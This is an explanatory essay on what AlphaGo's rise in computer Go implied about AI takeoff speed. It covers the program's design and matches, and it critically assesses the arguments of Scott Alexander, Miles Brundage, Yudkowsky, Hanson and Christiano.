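# What AlphaGo implied about AI takeoff: Scott Alexander's argument from Go, Miles Brundage's "AlphaGo and AI Progress", and later reassessments

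## Computer Go, AlphaGo and the match against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought in 2014, built it. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the game's history, by four games to one. Until October 2015, no program had beaten a professional without a head start.

The speed of this progress interested people who think about the future of AI. They call AI's passage from below human ability to far above it "takeoff", and they disagree about whether it will take decades or days. The human range is the span of ability at a task from a weak human performer to the best one, and the crossing time is how long AI takes to go from the bottom of that range to above its top. Programs have already crossed the human range in Go. Is their crossing time evidence of how quickly AI will surpass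 people in general?

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist behind the blog Slate Star Codex, used the history of computer Go in his 2016 "Superintelligence FAQ" to argue that AI might pass through the range of human ability quickly. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote "AlphaGo and AI Progress". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published it on 8 March 2016, the day before the match with Lee began.

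### Go, its ranks and the Elo scale

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move, but a player who completely surrounds an opposing group takes it off the board. Whoever encloses more of the board wins. Black goes first, so White gets a few points in compensation (7.5 in the matches against Fan Hui and Lee).

Go has short rules, but the method that had worked for chess failed on it. A chess program looks ahead through possible sequences of moves, stops at some depth, and judges the position there with a scoring formula. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the *Nature* paper that described AlphaGo, gives about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game for chess, compared with about 250 and 150 for Go. That makes roughly 10^124 possible sequences for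 chess and 10^360 for Go. The larger number was only part of the difficulty, since no computer can search 10^124 sequences either. Counting the pieces in chess gives a fair idea of who is ahead, but Go stones are all the same, and the fate of a group can depend on fighting that has not happened yet, so nobody knew how to write a good scoring formula for Go.

Amateur Go ranks start at around 30 kyu for beginners, count down to 1 kyu, and then count up from 1 dan to 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 dan to 9 dan. One amateur rank is worth about one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player puts on the board before the game starts, so a 3 dan amateur who gives a 1 dan two stones should win about half the time. Professional ranks are much closer together, at perhaps a quarter to a third of a stone each, and the whole professional scale spans only two or three stones.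 Measured in stones, nearly all of the range of human skill in Go is therefore below professional level.

Researchers who compare programs mostly use Elo ratings, which come from chess. The difference between two ratings gives the expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Equal players have d = 0 and an expected score of one half. With a lead of 800 points, the power of ten is 10^(−2), or 0.01, and the expected score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99, so the stronger player should win about 99 games in 100. For a lead of 230 points, the formula gives 79%. Silver and colleagues give the same figure and equate such a lead with roughly one amateur dan rank on KGS, an online Go server. Each rating list sets its own zero, so only differences within a list are meaningful, and players rated 2,900 on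 two different lists need not be equally strong.

### Computer Go before and after 2015

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1968 | Albert Zobrist writes the first Go program |
| 2006 | Rémi Coulom introduces Monte Carlo tree search |
| 2009 | Programs using it hold low amateur dan ranks on KGS |
| 2012 | The program Zen beats Takemiya Masaki, a 9 dan professional, with four handicap stones |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo beats Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 |
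| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0 |

Go programs were weak for most of this history. In 1998 very strong players could still beat a program after giving it 25 to 30 stones, a handicap that almost no human would accept. Programmers had mostly tried to write down what experts know, and the resulting programs played well in familiar situations but badly in unfamiliar ones.

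Coulom's method did not use the scoring formula. To judge a position, the program plays the game out to the end many times with random or nearly random moves and counts how often each side wins. It keeps a tree of the positions it has tried and spends more of its later playouts on the branches that are doing well. With this method, programs reached the level of strong amateurs. Zen reached 5 dan on KGS in 2011, and in 2014 Crazy Stone won a game against a 6 dan amateur without a handicap, though it lost the match. Top professionals could still give the best programs a three-stone handicap and win, according to *AlphaGo*, a set of course notes from the University of Alberta.

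### How the 2016 program worked

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of numbers that training adjusts using examples. Silver and Hassabis (2016) explained in *AlphaGo*, a post on Google's research blog, that a policy network proposes likely moves, so the search need not try them all, and a value network estimates the winner, so the search need not run to the end of the game. DeepMind trained these networks in stages.

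In the first stage, DeepMind trained a policy network to imitate human players. The network takes a board position and returns a probability for each legal move. Its training data was 29.4 million positions from 160,000 KGS games by players of 6 to 9 dan, less a million positions held back for testing. Training took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs). At its best, the network predicted the human's move in 57% of the test positions, against 44.4% for the best earlier network. The match program used a version that scored 55.4%, because the most accurate setup was more than ten times slower and a slow network leaves less time for search. DeepMind also trained a much cruder policy that was right only 24.2% of the time but took 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the full network.

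In the next stage, self-play, a copy of the policy network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less probable. The network played 1.28 million games in one day on 50 GPUs, and then beat the original more than 80% of the time. Without lookahead, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network trained only on human games had won 11% against Pachi.

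The value network takes a position and predicts who will win. DeepMind first trained it on the human games, but this failed because successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share a result, so the network memorised results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. The errors were then 0.226 and 0.234, close enough to show that what the network had learned also applied to new positions.

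The tree search joins the pieces. For every move *a* it has considered in a position *s*, the program stores the average result so far, Q(s,a), the number of simulations that went through the move, N(s,a), and the probability the policy network gave it, P(s,a). A simulation then runs like this:

1. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly takes the move with the largest Q(s,a) + u(s,a), where the bonus u is proportional to P(s,a) / (1 + N(s,a)). The bonus steers early simulations towards moves the policy network favours and shrinks as visits pile up, after which the actual results dominate.
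2. At a position on the edge of the tree, the value network gives an estimate v. The crude, fast policy also plays the game out to the end, with result z. The program combines them as (1 − λ)v + λz, with λ set to 0.5.
3. It passes this number back along the path and updates Q and N for each move on the way.

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. It played better when the probabilities P came from the network that imitated humans than when they came from the stronger self-play network. Silver and colleagues suppose this is because humans spread their choices over several promising moves, while self-play training settles on one. Self-play helped AlphaGo through the value network instead.

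For the paper the team ran a tournament among programs at about five seconds per move:

| Program | Processors | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| GnuGo | 1 CPU | 431 |
| Pachi | 16 CPUs | 1,298 |
| Zen | 8 CPUs | 1,888 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 CPUs | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo, single machine | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, distributed | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3,140 |

Single-machine AlphaGo won 494 of its 495 games against other programs. Giving four handicap stones, it still won 77% against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. (White kept the 7.5 points in these games, so the handicap was slightly smaller than four stones usually are.)

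AlphaGo's extra hardware does not account for its lead over its rivals. Even with one GPU and two seconds a move, it rated 2,181, about 250 points above Crazy Stone. Its strength came from combining several components. The policy network without search rated 1,517, below Crazy Stone. With search, AlphaGo rated 2,416 without the value network and 2,177 without the playouts, and it needed both to reach 2,890.

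### Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

Fan Hui, a 2 dan professional and winner of the last three European championships, played the distributed version of AlphaGo on 5–9 October 2015. He lost all five formal games but won two of five faster, informal ones. DeepMind kept the match secret until the *Nature* paper appeared in late January 2016. In *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, Conn (2016) quoted the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called the result very impressive but hesitated to rank it with Garry Kasparov's loss to the chess computer Deep Blue, because the best Go players were considerably stronger than Fan.

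Lee was one of those players, a 9 dan professional whom Google DeepMind credits with 18 world titles. The match ran from 9 to 15 March 2016 in Seoul. Each player had two hours, then 60 seconds a move in overtime. AlphaGo won the first three games and so the match. Its play at move 37 in game two struck professionals most, and few of them would have considered it.

Lee won game four. Playing White, he took territory along the edges and in the corners and let AlphaGo build a large sphere of influence at the top and in the centre, which he then invaded. By move 76, commentators had begun to think his position was lost. His move 78, a wedge in the middle of the board, turned the game in his favour. According to the University of Alberta notes, Lee saw that every other move lost. AlphaGo answered badly but still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and that estimate collapsed only at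 move 87. AlphaGo then played a run of very poor moves, and Lee was ahead by move 92. He still had to protect his lead with almost no time left. The American Go E-Journal (2016) reported that he played for nearly two hours in his last overtime period. AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves and, according to the news report *Human Go champ scores surprise victory over supercomputer* (2016), nearly five hours.

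Google DeepMind gives move 78 a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. If that figure is the policy network's probability, P, the search formula would have given the move a tiny bonus, so few simulations would have explored it before Lee played it. The Go writer David Ormerod suspected a similar problem at the time. Monte Carlo tree search has a known weakness in that it can neglect an important line because it looks unpromising early on. This would explain why AlphaGo missed the move better than it explains why AlphaGo replied badly once the stone was on the board.

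Game five was close. AlphaGo made what looked like an early mistake. Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* that commentators went back and forth about who was ahead until Lee resigned after 280 moves.

Taken at face value, AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo points. But a player exactly as strong as Lee would win at least four of five games about 19% of the time, so the match alone does not show whether AlphaGo had passed the top of the human range in March 2016 or only reached it.

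The next version left much less room for doubt, winning all 60 fast games it played online against professionals around the start of 2017. In May it beat Ke Jie 3–0 in Wuzhen, China, running on a single machine. Ke lost the first game by half a point, but the margin is little evidence of how close the game was, because AlphaGo chose moves to maximize its probability of winning, regardless of the size of the win. In October DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play alone.

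Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, therefore takes 2017 as the date when programs passed the best human. It is harder to date when programs passed human beginners, because early programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. Grace relies on informed guesses, which put programs above beginners by 1987.

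## Scott Alexander's argument from Go to takeoff speed

Alexander (2016) made the argument from Go in *Superintelligence FAQ*, which he wrote for readers new to the subject. He posted the FAQ on 20 September 2016 to LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and adapted it loosely from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Two days later, in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016), Alexander asked his readers to help him test essays about AI risk. One was a draft of the FAQ, which probably contained the Go passage, since a blog copy from the following month, *What is superintelligence?* (2016), has the same text. He removed the authors' names and used birth dates to assign each reader one of five essays, four on AI risk and a placebo on another topic. He reported in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) that average concern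 about AI risk rose by half a point on a ten-point scale, with no significant difference between the four AI risk essays. Readers' average rating of how likely human-level AI was to become superintelligent within a year rose from 4.8 to 5.2. Alexander named fast takeoff as one of the two weak links in the case for worrying.

### Three speeds

Alexander distinguished takeoffs by how long AI spends in the human range. In a slow takeoff it spends decades there, and people see each stage coming. In a moderate takeoff it spends one or a few years there, and in a fast takeoff, days or weeks.

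Alexander gave dates for a hypothetical moderate takeoff. By 2047 some AIs have vaguely human abilities, at about the level of a young child. In late 2065 they are still less intelligent than a smart adult, and by 2066 they are far smarter than Einstein.

These labels later shifted. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on his later blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander discussed Tom Davidson's forecast that AI would take about three years to go from doing 20% of human jobs to doing all of them. He wrote that people, himself included, had been calling this "slow". It would be moderate by his 2016 definitions.

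### The comparison with Go

Alexander expected a moderate takeoff because it matches "the history of computer Go" if every date is moved fifty years later. In 1997 the best program, Handtalk, won NT$250,000 for beating an 11-year-old who had given it 11 handicap stones. As late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Adding fifty years to these dates gives 2047, late 2065 and 2066.

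Alexander's argument extends from Go to general AI only if three premises hold. Go programs must have crossed the human range quickly, at least at the end. The range of human intelligence must be narrow, so that the speed was not peculiar to Go. And general AI must develop the way Go programs did. Alexander argued for the first two premises and mostly assumed the third.

He supported the first premise with two figures. Programs took eighteen years to go from "dumber than children" to better than any human, and six months to go from never having beaten a professional to beating a champion. Both figures need some explanation.

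The eighteen years start from Handtalk's prize match, but "dumber than children" understates the program's strength. computer-go.info, a website that lists matches between people and Go programs, records that Handtalk won two of three games, each against a different trainee professional from Taiwan. Such trainees were typically in their early teens and about as strong as a European 6 dan amateur, a level that very few adults reach. In computer-go.info's *1998 Ing Computer Goe Cup* (1998), Handtalk's programmer, Chen Zhixing, described how a modified version beat a weaker child, a ten-year-old girl of about 1 dan, without a handicap.

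Handtalk's overall strength, the starting point of the eighteen years, is uncertain by about a dozen ranks. It needed 11 stones against a 6 dan, which suggests about 6 kyu. But in July 1997 it lost with a 25-stone handicap to Janice Kim, a 1 dan professional, although Müller notes in *Computer Go Game Records* that she won by only a few points. If Kim counts as roughly a 7 dan amateur, that result suggests 19 kyu or worse. Some of the difference may come from how well each opponent knew the program. According to computer-go.info, a person who studies a program's weaknesses can gain nine stones or more against it.

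The climb was also uneven. The Ing Foundation's prize paid more for each smaller handicap. Programs won the 17-stone prize in 1991, the 15- and 13-stone prizes in 1995 and the 11-stone prize in 1997. They then stalled at nine stones, where the challenger lost all three games in 1998, 1999 and 2000. Charles Matthews, a 3 dan amateur, told the Taipei Times (2006) that the top programs might have improved from 8 kyu to 7 kyu. He doubted even that, because a 7 kyu program should have given him trouble with nine stones, and it didn't. Nearly all the improvement in Alexander's eighteen years seems to have come in the last ten, after the arrival of Monte Carlo tree search.

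The six months cover only the narrow professional range at the top of the scale. They also start late, since AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in early October 2015 and so can't have been far below professional strength in September. (The claim that no program had beaten a professional is true only for the full board. The program MoGo won an even game against a 2 dan professional on the 9 by 9 board in February 2009.) AlphaGo also wasn't "far smarter than Einstein" in March 2016, when it lost a game to Lee. That description better fits the version that beat Ke Jie a year later.

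Go looks like a moderate takeoff if we measure from near professional level. If we measure from Handtalk, which was already better than many human players, the takeoff lasted 18 years, which is closer to what Alexander called slow. His own imaginary scenario is also long when measured from a low starting point, with 19 years between an AI at the level of a young child and one that outdoes Einstein.

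### Two scales of intelligence

Alexander's second premise, that the human range is narrow, rests on two invented scales. On both, AI starts at the level of a rat in 2020 and gains two points a year. He warned that real IQ does not work like these scales.

| Level | First scale | Years after rat level | Second scale | Years after rat level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatworm | – | – | 10 | – |
| Rat | 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
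| Chimp | 30 | 10 | 60 | 15 |
| Village idiot | 60 | 25 | 90 | 30 |
| Average human | 100 | 45 | 98 | 34 |
| Einstein | 200 | 95 | 100 | 35 |

At the same pace of progress, going from the village idiot to Einstein takes (200 − 60)/2 = 70 years on the first scale and (100 − 90)/2 = 5 years on the second, so the choice of scale produces the whole difference. (Alexander's dates for the first scale are all five years late, but the gaps between them are right except for the first step.)

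He preferred the second scale because of how human intelligence evolved. By his figures, evolution took about fifty million years and major changes to several brain structures to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimps, but only about five million years and very minor changes to get from chimps to humans. The step from an average human to Einstein needed no evolution, only random variation within one species. He wrote that the first scale is "loading the dice" by giving that last step fifty years.

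But the second scale does not follow from these figures. If points were proportional to evolutionary time, and the fifty million years from rat to chimp were worth 30 points, the five million years from chimp to human would be worth 3, but Alexander gave the step from chimp to village idiot 30. He was roughly illustrating a narrow range rather than measuring one, and the figure of five years is no better supported than the figure of 70.

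A rate of two points a year is also meaningful only if researchers find each point about equally hard to gain. The time evolution took is a good guide to this only if evolution was working on the same problem. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, disputes that it was. The review argues that evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, and that it is not clear humans are disproportionately better at this than earlier hominids were. An engineer who aimed directly at science and technology could probably build something with a chimp-sized brain that was humanlike but somewhat worse. The step from chimp to human, which looks sudden in evolution, would then be gradual for AI.

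The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a more general version of this reply in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that someone will usually work out how to build a slightly worse version of a thing before anyone builds the thing itself. Richard Ngo criticised Christiano's treatment of the chimp comparison in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, but called the arguments speculative and moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

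Culture is another possible explanation for the human jump. According to *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, the abilities of ancestral humans rose smoothly as their brains improved, but these gains made little difference until people could pass on what they had learned to the next generation. If so, individual chimp and human brains may be fairly close, as Alexander supposed, with much of the difference in what they achieve coming from accumulated knowledge.

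The part of Alexander's argument about Einstein and the village idiot holds up best against these objections, because two people do share nearly the same brain design. But Go fits this part poorly. Beginners and champions also share that design, yet programs took many years to progress from beginner to champion level. Alexander could fairly answer that a Go beginner lacks practice rather than intelligence, but then the history of Go is little evidence about the distance from the village idiot to Einstein.

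### Why takeoff might be fast

Alexander's separate argument for a takeoff of days or weeks hardly depends on Go. In the *Superintelligence FAQ* he put AlphaGo's computing power at about 0.5 petaflops, against almost 100 for TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer that was then the world's fastest. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, not a trillion as he wrote.) If Google built a human-level AI on hardware like AlphaGo's and the Chinese government moved it to TaihuLight, the AI would have 200 times the computing power overnight.

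He thought this could help in two ways. The AI might become more intelligent, because brain size correlates with intelligence across species and among people. He guessed that its IQ might rise from 100 to 200 or 300. Even if its intelligence did not increase, the AI might think the same thoughts 200 times faster. An Einstein who needed five years per breakthrough would then need about nine days, or about two hours on a supercomputer another hundred times faster.

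To support the first effect, Alexander argued that evolution had too little time in the "few hundred thousand years since australopithecines" to find complicated new algorithms, so it must mostly have added neurons. But australopithecines died out about two million years ago, so evolution had much more time to make other kinds of changes.

AlphaGo gives a rough check on how much extra hardware can help. In the tournament that Silver and colleagues ran, the distributed version used 22 times as many GPUs as the single-machine version and rated 250 Elo points higher, enough to win about 81% of games between them. If every 22-fold increase in hardware brought the same gain, 200 times the hardware would add about 430 points, for a score of about 92%. That is a large improvement, but much smaller than the gap between an average player and a champion. This estimate comes from only one program, and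 the extra hardware went into search rather than a larger network.

A supercomputer gets its speed by doing many operations at once, so it would speed up a train of thought by much less than 200 times if each step needs the result of the last. AI Impacts also objects on economic grounds that if more hardware brought such large gains, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time they reached human level. The transfer would cause a jump only if developers had left an inexpensive 200-fold gain unused.

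### The breakthrough series

Alexander's last reason for expecting a fast takeoff was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes discoveries about AI and uses each one to speed up the next. His example starts on 1 January with an AI that makes 40 breakthroughs a year, or one every 9.125 days. Each breakthrough makes it 10% faster. He read this as making each interval 10% shorter than the one before, so the total time for all the breakthroughs, however many there are, is

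9.125 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 9.125 / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 91 days.

After 21 breakthroughs the AI makes about one a day, and after 129 about one a second. The series reaches its limit in early April, and only a physical barrier can stop it. Alexander's own dates are a few days earlier than this calculation gives. The number of breakthroughs reaches infinity in a finite time because the time left is always ten times the next interval. Alexander called this growth exponential, but exponential growth never reaches infinity in a finite time.

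The result depends on the gain staying at 10%, and Alexander gave no evidence that it would. If each gain is instead half the last, the intervals shrink by 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. They never fall below about 7.4 days, and the AI goes from 40 breakthroughs a year to 49 and levels off. If the gain declines more gently, as 10% divided by the number of the breakthrough (10%, 5%, 3.3%), progress accelerates without a finite limit, but slowly. After a hundred breakthroughs, which take more than a year and a half, the AI still needs over five days for each one.

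Discoveries may also get harder as the easy ones run out. If each breakthrough takes *h* times as much work as the one before, each interval is 0.9*h* times the last. The explosion happens only if *h* is below about 1.11. If each breakthrough takes 12% more work than the last, the intervals get longer, even though the AI still gets 10% faster each time.

Alexander anticipated the objection that he was extrapolating a trend too far. He replied that people would once have thought the modern economy's growth absurd, and that Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, lasted longer than sceptics expected. The world economy's growth did speed up enormously over two thousand years, but it has not kept up with the extrapolation he praised. He put the economy's present doubling time at ten years, but at the roughly 3% annual growth of recent decades it is more than twenty.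 AI Impacts argues more broadly that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely go fast and far enough to dominate, so someone who expects this one to do so needs a specific reason. Alexander himself called the loop only "one more possibility" to worry about.

### Time to prepare

Speed mattered to Alexander because it determines how long people can safely wait to address the risks of AI. On his first scale, AI takes fifty years to go from average human intelligence to matching Einstein. People alive then could spend those years testing and correcting systems no cleverer than themselves, so people in 2016 could reasonably leave the problem to them. On his second scale, AI matches Einstein after one year, and after six it is as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond the village idiot.

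He was answering the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Alexander took the comparison literally and imagined 100 colonists whose number doubles every twenty years on a planet that can support 10 billion. They start thinking about overpopulation only when Mars is three-quarters full. Alexander calculated that this happens after 458 years and that Mars is full after 464, but the correct figures are about 523 and 532. The colonists still ignore the problem for more than five centuries and then have a little over eight years to solve it.

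## Whether AlphaGo was a sudden jump, and whether general AI would make one

Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, called AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength". Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, agreed that the win was impressive but thought much of the jump came from resources rather than better algorithms. DeepMind had used far more hardware and people than earlier Go programmers, and possibly more data. Brundage wanted to adjust for these differences before judging how much the field had progressed.

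### Adjusting for hardware and effort

The largest version of AlphaGo in the *Nature* paper ran on 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. Brundage found no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs, and the only one he knew to use GPUs was Facebook's darkfmcts3, which used up to 64. Adding hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 Elo to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional strength.

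AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs therefore depends on which version we compare. The table uses ratings from DeepMind's tests, where Crazy Stone rated 1,929. It converts each lead into years by assuming that programs had been gaining one amateur dan a year (about 230 points), the pace Bostrom gave in 2014.

| Version of AlphaGo | Lead over Crazy Stone (Elo) | Years of progress at the earlier pace |
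|---|---|---|
| Distributed, 176 GPUs | 1,211 | 5.3 |
| Single machine, 8 GPUs | 961 | 4.2 |
| Single machine, 1 GPU | 252 | 1.1 |

With eight GPUs, AlphaGo was about four years ahead of Crazy Stone. With one GPU, it was only about a year ahead, which is barely a discontinuity. The eight-GPU comparison is probably fairer, and eight seems a reasonable number since Facebook already used 64. Going from one GPU to 176 added 959 Elo points, and 709 of those came from the first seven extra GPUs, so a single GPU may have been too slow to keep up with the search.

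DeepMind's rivals were also improving. Facebook had only one or two people working on Go, but its program darkfmcts3 gained two or three dan in a few months and reached a solid 5 dan on KGS. That gain would have taken two or three years at the earlier pace. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly after its developers added neural networks. So neural networks were already improving Go programs faster than the old trend, and some of the jump would have come without DeepMind.

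AlphaGo's team had 15 to 20 people, including David Silver and Aja Huang, who were already experts in computer Go. Brundage argued that we should expect a team like this to make progress. He would have found the result more significant if DeepMind had taken the program it used for Atari video games, applied it to Go and done equally well.

He overstated AlphaGo's strength in one respect, writing that it beat all existing programs even without tree search. It beat them without playouts, but it still used tree search. The policy network with no search at all was weaker than Crazy Stone.

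Brundage also pointed out that timing affects the size of a jump. If DeepMind had started ten or twenty years later, the same algorithms on the hardware available by then might have gone from amateur to superhuman play in one step. Hardware gets cheaper whether or not anyone uses it for Go, so the longer a field goes without serious investment, the bigger the jump when somebody invests.

### Forecasts of computer Go

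Forecasters had disagreed widely about when programs would beat the best humans. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend and predicted superhuman play in four years. Brundage counted this as one year off, though it was two years off by Grace's date of 2017. In 2014 Bostrom wrote that programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept gaining a dan a year. Crazy Stone's programmer, Rémi Coulom, also thought it would take about ten years. Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Brundage in early 2015 that it would take at most five.

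Yamashita's forecast was accurate partly by luck. Progress slowed after he made it, and Brundage conceded that anyone who repeated the exercise with the newer data in early 2015 would probably have got a later, less accurate date, though he doubted it would have been ten years away.

The game developer Alex Champandard recalled a more useful prediction. About a year before the news, a gathering of game AI experts had generally agreed that Google or someone else could speed up progress in Go with a concerted effort. They were right, but nobody could have used this to predict a date without also knowing who was about to make the effort, and few people outside DeepMind knew that. On the prediction site Metaculus, the probability of a computer victory at the top level rose from 30% to 90% after the Fan Hui result.

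Brundage made his own extrapolation for the match against Lee. DeepMind had measured the effect of hardware at two seconds a move, and he extended the trend to the equivalent of about five minutes a move. This gave AlphaGo a rating of around 3,500, about Lee's level, without any improvement in its algorithms. A rougher calculation gives a similar result, about 3,550 for the distributed version. Going from 8 GPUs to 176 added 250 points, so if extra thinking time helps as much as extra hardware, 150 times as much time would add about 400.

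Brundage later scored his forecasts for 2017 in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018). His Brier score was 0.22, on a scale where zero is perfect and saying 50% every time earns 0.25. He did best on subjects he knew well and where he could extrapolate from numbers, and worse where he relied on a few bullish experts.

The apparent size of the jump also depends on the measure. Alexander counted six months from no program having beaten a professional to AlphaGo beating a champion, but a first win is a threshold, which programs can cross quickly even when they improve smoothly. By the Elo formula, a program that steadily gains 230 points a year goes from winning one game in ten against a given player to winning nine in ten in about 3.3 years. AlphaGo was faster than that, so its playing strength did jump, but by less than the list of firsts suggests.

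### One company's lead

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had been arguing with the economist Robin Hanson since 2008 about "foom", a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities. Yudkowsky thought a single project could get far ahead of everyone else, while Hanson expected many firms to advance together, each relying on the others' work.

During the match against Lee, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that AlphaGo fitted his side of the debate: "One company with a big insight jumped way ahead of everyone else." As far as he knew, DeepMind had not worked with the companies that sold Go programs, and it used few of the refinements in the best open-source ones. It kept Monte Carlo tree search and built most of the rest afresh, with learning methods similar to those of its Atari player. After AlphaGo lost game four, he added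 the caveat that machines might remain partly superhuman, but with flaws people can exploit, for longer than he had thought.

Facebook's and Zen's use of neural networks weakens this account somewhat, since DeepMind was not alone in seeing that they could help. The value network was more distinctive, and that one idea still gave DeepMind a large advantage. Without it, AlphaGo on a single machine lost about half of its lead over Crazy Stone.

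Hanson replied that this sort of lead is normal for a single product. A small team working in secret can sometimes make one innovation that matters greatly to its firm's product. A nation's economy grows much more steadily because it combines the work of many firms, and no single innovation changes the total much. He thought AI that could do nearly all the mental work in an economy would be more like a nation than a product, so a Go program was weak evidence about it. To persuade him, Yudkowsky's side would need a dataset of software projects showing that some kinds of AI produce unusually large and general gains. Hanson thought a local foom was possible but got too much attention.

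He gave a reason for this in an April 2016 conversation that Open Philanthropy (2016) wrote up. The brain seems to consist of many different modules, and a single task may use many of them, so improving one module does little to improve performance on the whole task. For example, if a task spends equal time in 20 modules and one becomes ten times faster, the task takes only 4.5% less time. AlphaGo had only a few main parts, so improving one could make a big difference. The Go match couldn't settle whether general AI would need many separate modules, which was the point in dispute.

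### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. A single network now both proposed moves and estimated the winner, and DeepMind dropped the random playouts. The program started by playing at random. Before each move in a game against itself, it ran a tree search guided by the network, and the search usually found better moves than the network alone. Training then shifted the network's proposals towards the search's moves and its estimates towards the game results. Each improved network guided the next round of searches.

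AlphaGo Zero beat an earlier version of AlphaGo 100–0 after three days of training, according to the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017). This settled Brundage's question about data, since the program did not need human games. He had written beforehand that success with self-play alone should raise our estimate of how far such methods would scale.

Going from random play to superhuman play in three days is a fast takeoff by Alexander's 2016 labels. But the three days cover only the training of one program, after DeepMind had spent years working out what to build. That training also used a great deal of computation. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero.

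Yudkowsky took the result as further evidence for his side. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, he recalled Hanson's argument that accumulated knowledge and specialised components would keep AI progress gradual. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it. Yudkowsky had also expected fast progress to come mainly from AI improving itself, but Go programs went from nowhere near beating a professional to far beyond all of them in about two years without such self-improvement. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against such speed.

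He anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system, in which a program can generate any number of practice games and always determine who won. He replied that people had still needed centuries to learn Go. He wanted opponents who assumed that the real world contains facts no AI could learn quickly to say so openly, so that everyone could watch for evidence against that assumption.

Hanson called AlphaGo Zero an impressive new tool, but one of many. Computer scientists already had simple, general methods that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He argued that most real problems still needed complicated combinations of such tools, and that one more tool was little evidence that these combinations would soon be unnecessary. He had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

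That estimate now looks much too long, but Hanson was right that AlphaGo Zero was weak evidence about general AI. Brundage had made a similar distinction in 2016 between general methods for building narrow systems and general methods for building general ones. DeepMind could apply its training method to other games, but a network trained on Go could only play Go.

### Thin fields and crowded ones

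Paul Christiano had a different reason to doubt that general AI would jump as AlphaGo did. He expected a "slow takeoff", meaning that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, though he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas growth of about 3% a year doubles output every 25 years. Christiano's "slow" takeoff is therefore much faster than the one Alexander called slow in 2016, which would take decades.

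Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this at length in late 2021, and Alexander summarised the debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Yudkowsky repeatedly cited AlphaGo as an example of sudden progress. Christiano replied that too few people had cared about computer Go to fill in the steps that would have made the progress gradual. He expected far fewer such jumps with hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars in AI, because someone would already have made each easy improvement. Yudkowsky was mildly sceptical that so much money would come, since he thought regulation would make AI products hard to deploy.

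Brundage's figures support Christiano on Go. The jump came when a company put about ten times as many people on the problem as Facebook had, and used more hardware than any earlier program had. But money alone would not have been enough. In a 2021 comment on the debate, which Alexander quoted, the writer Gwern Branwen pointed out that progress in Monte Carlo tree search had stalled before AlphaGo, and that programs using nothing else were still far below human champions. On this view, a long smooth trend comes from a series of inventions whose gains each level off, and it continues only if somebody finds the next one.

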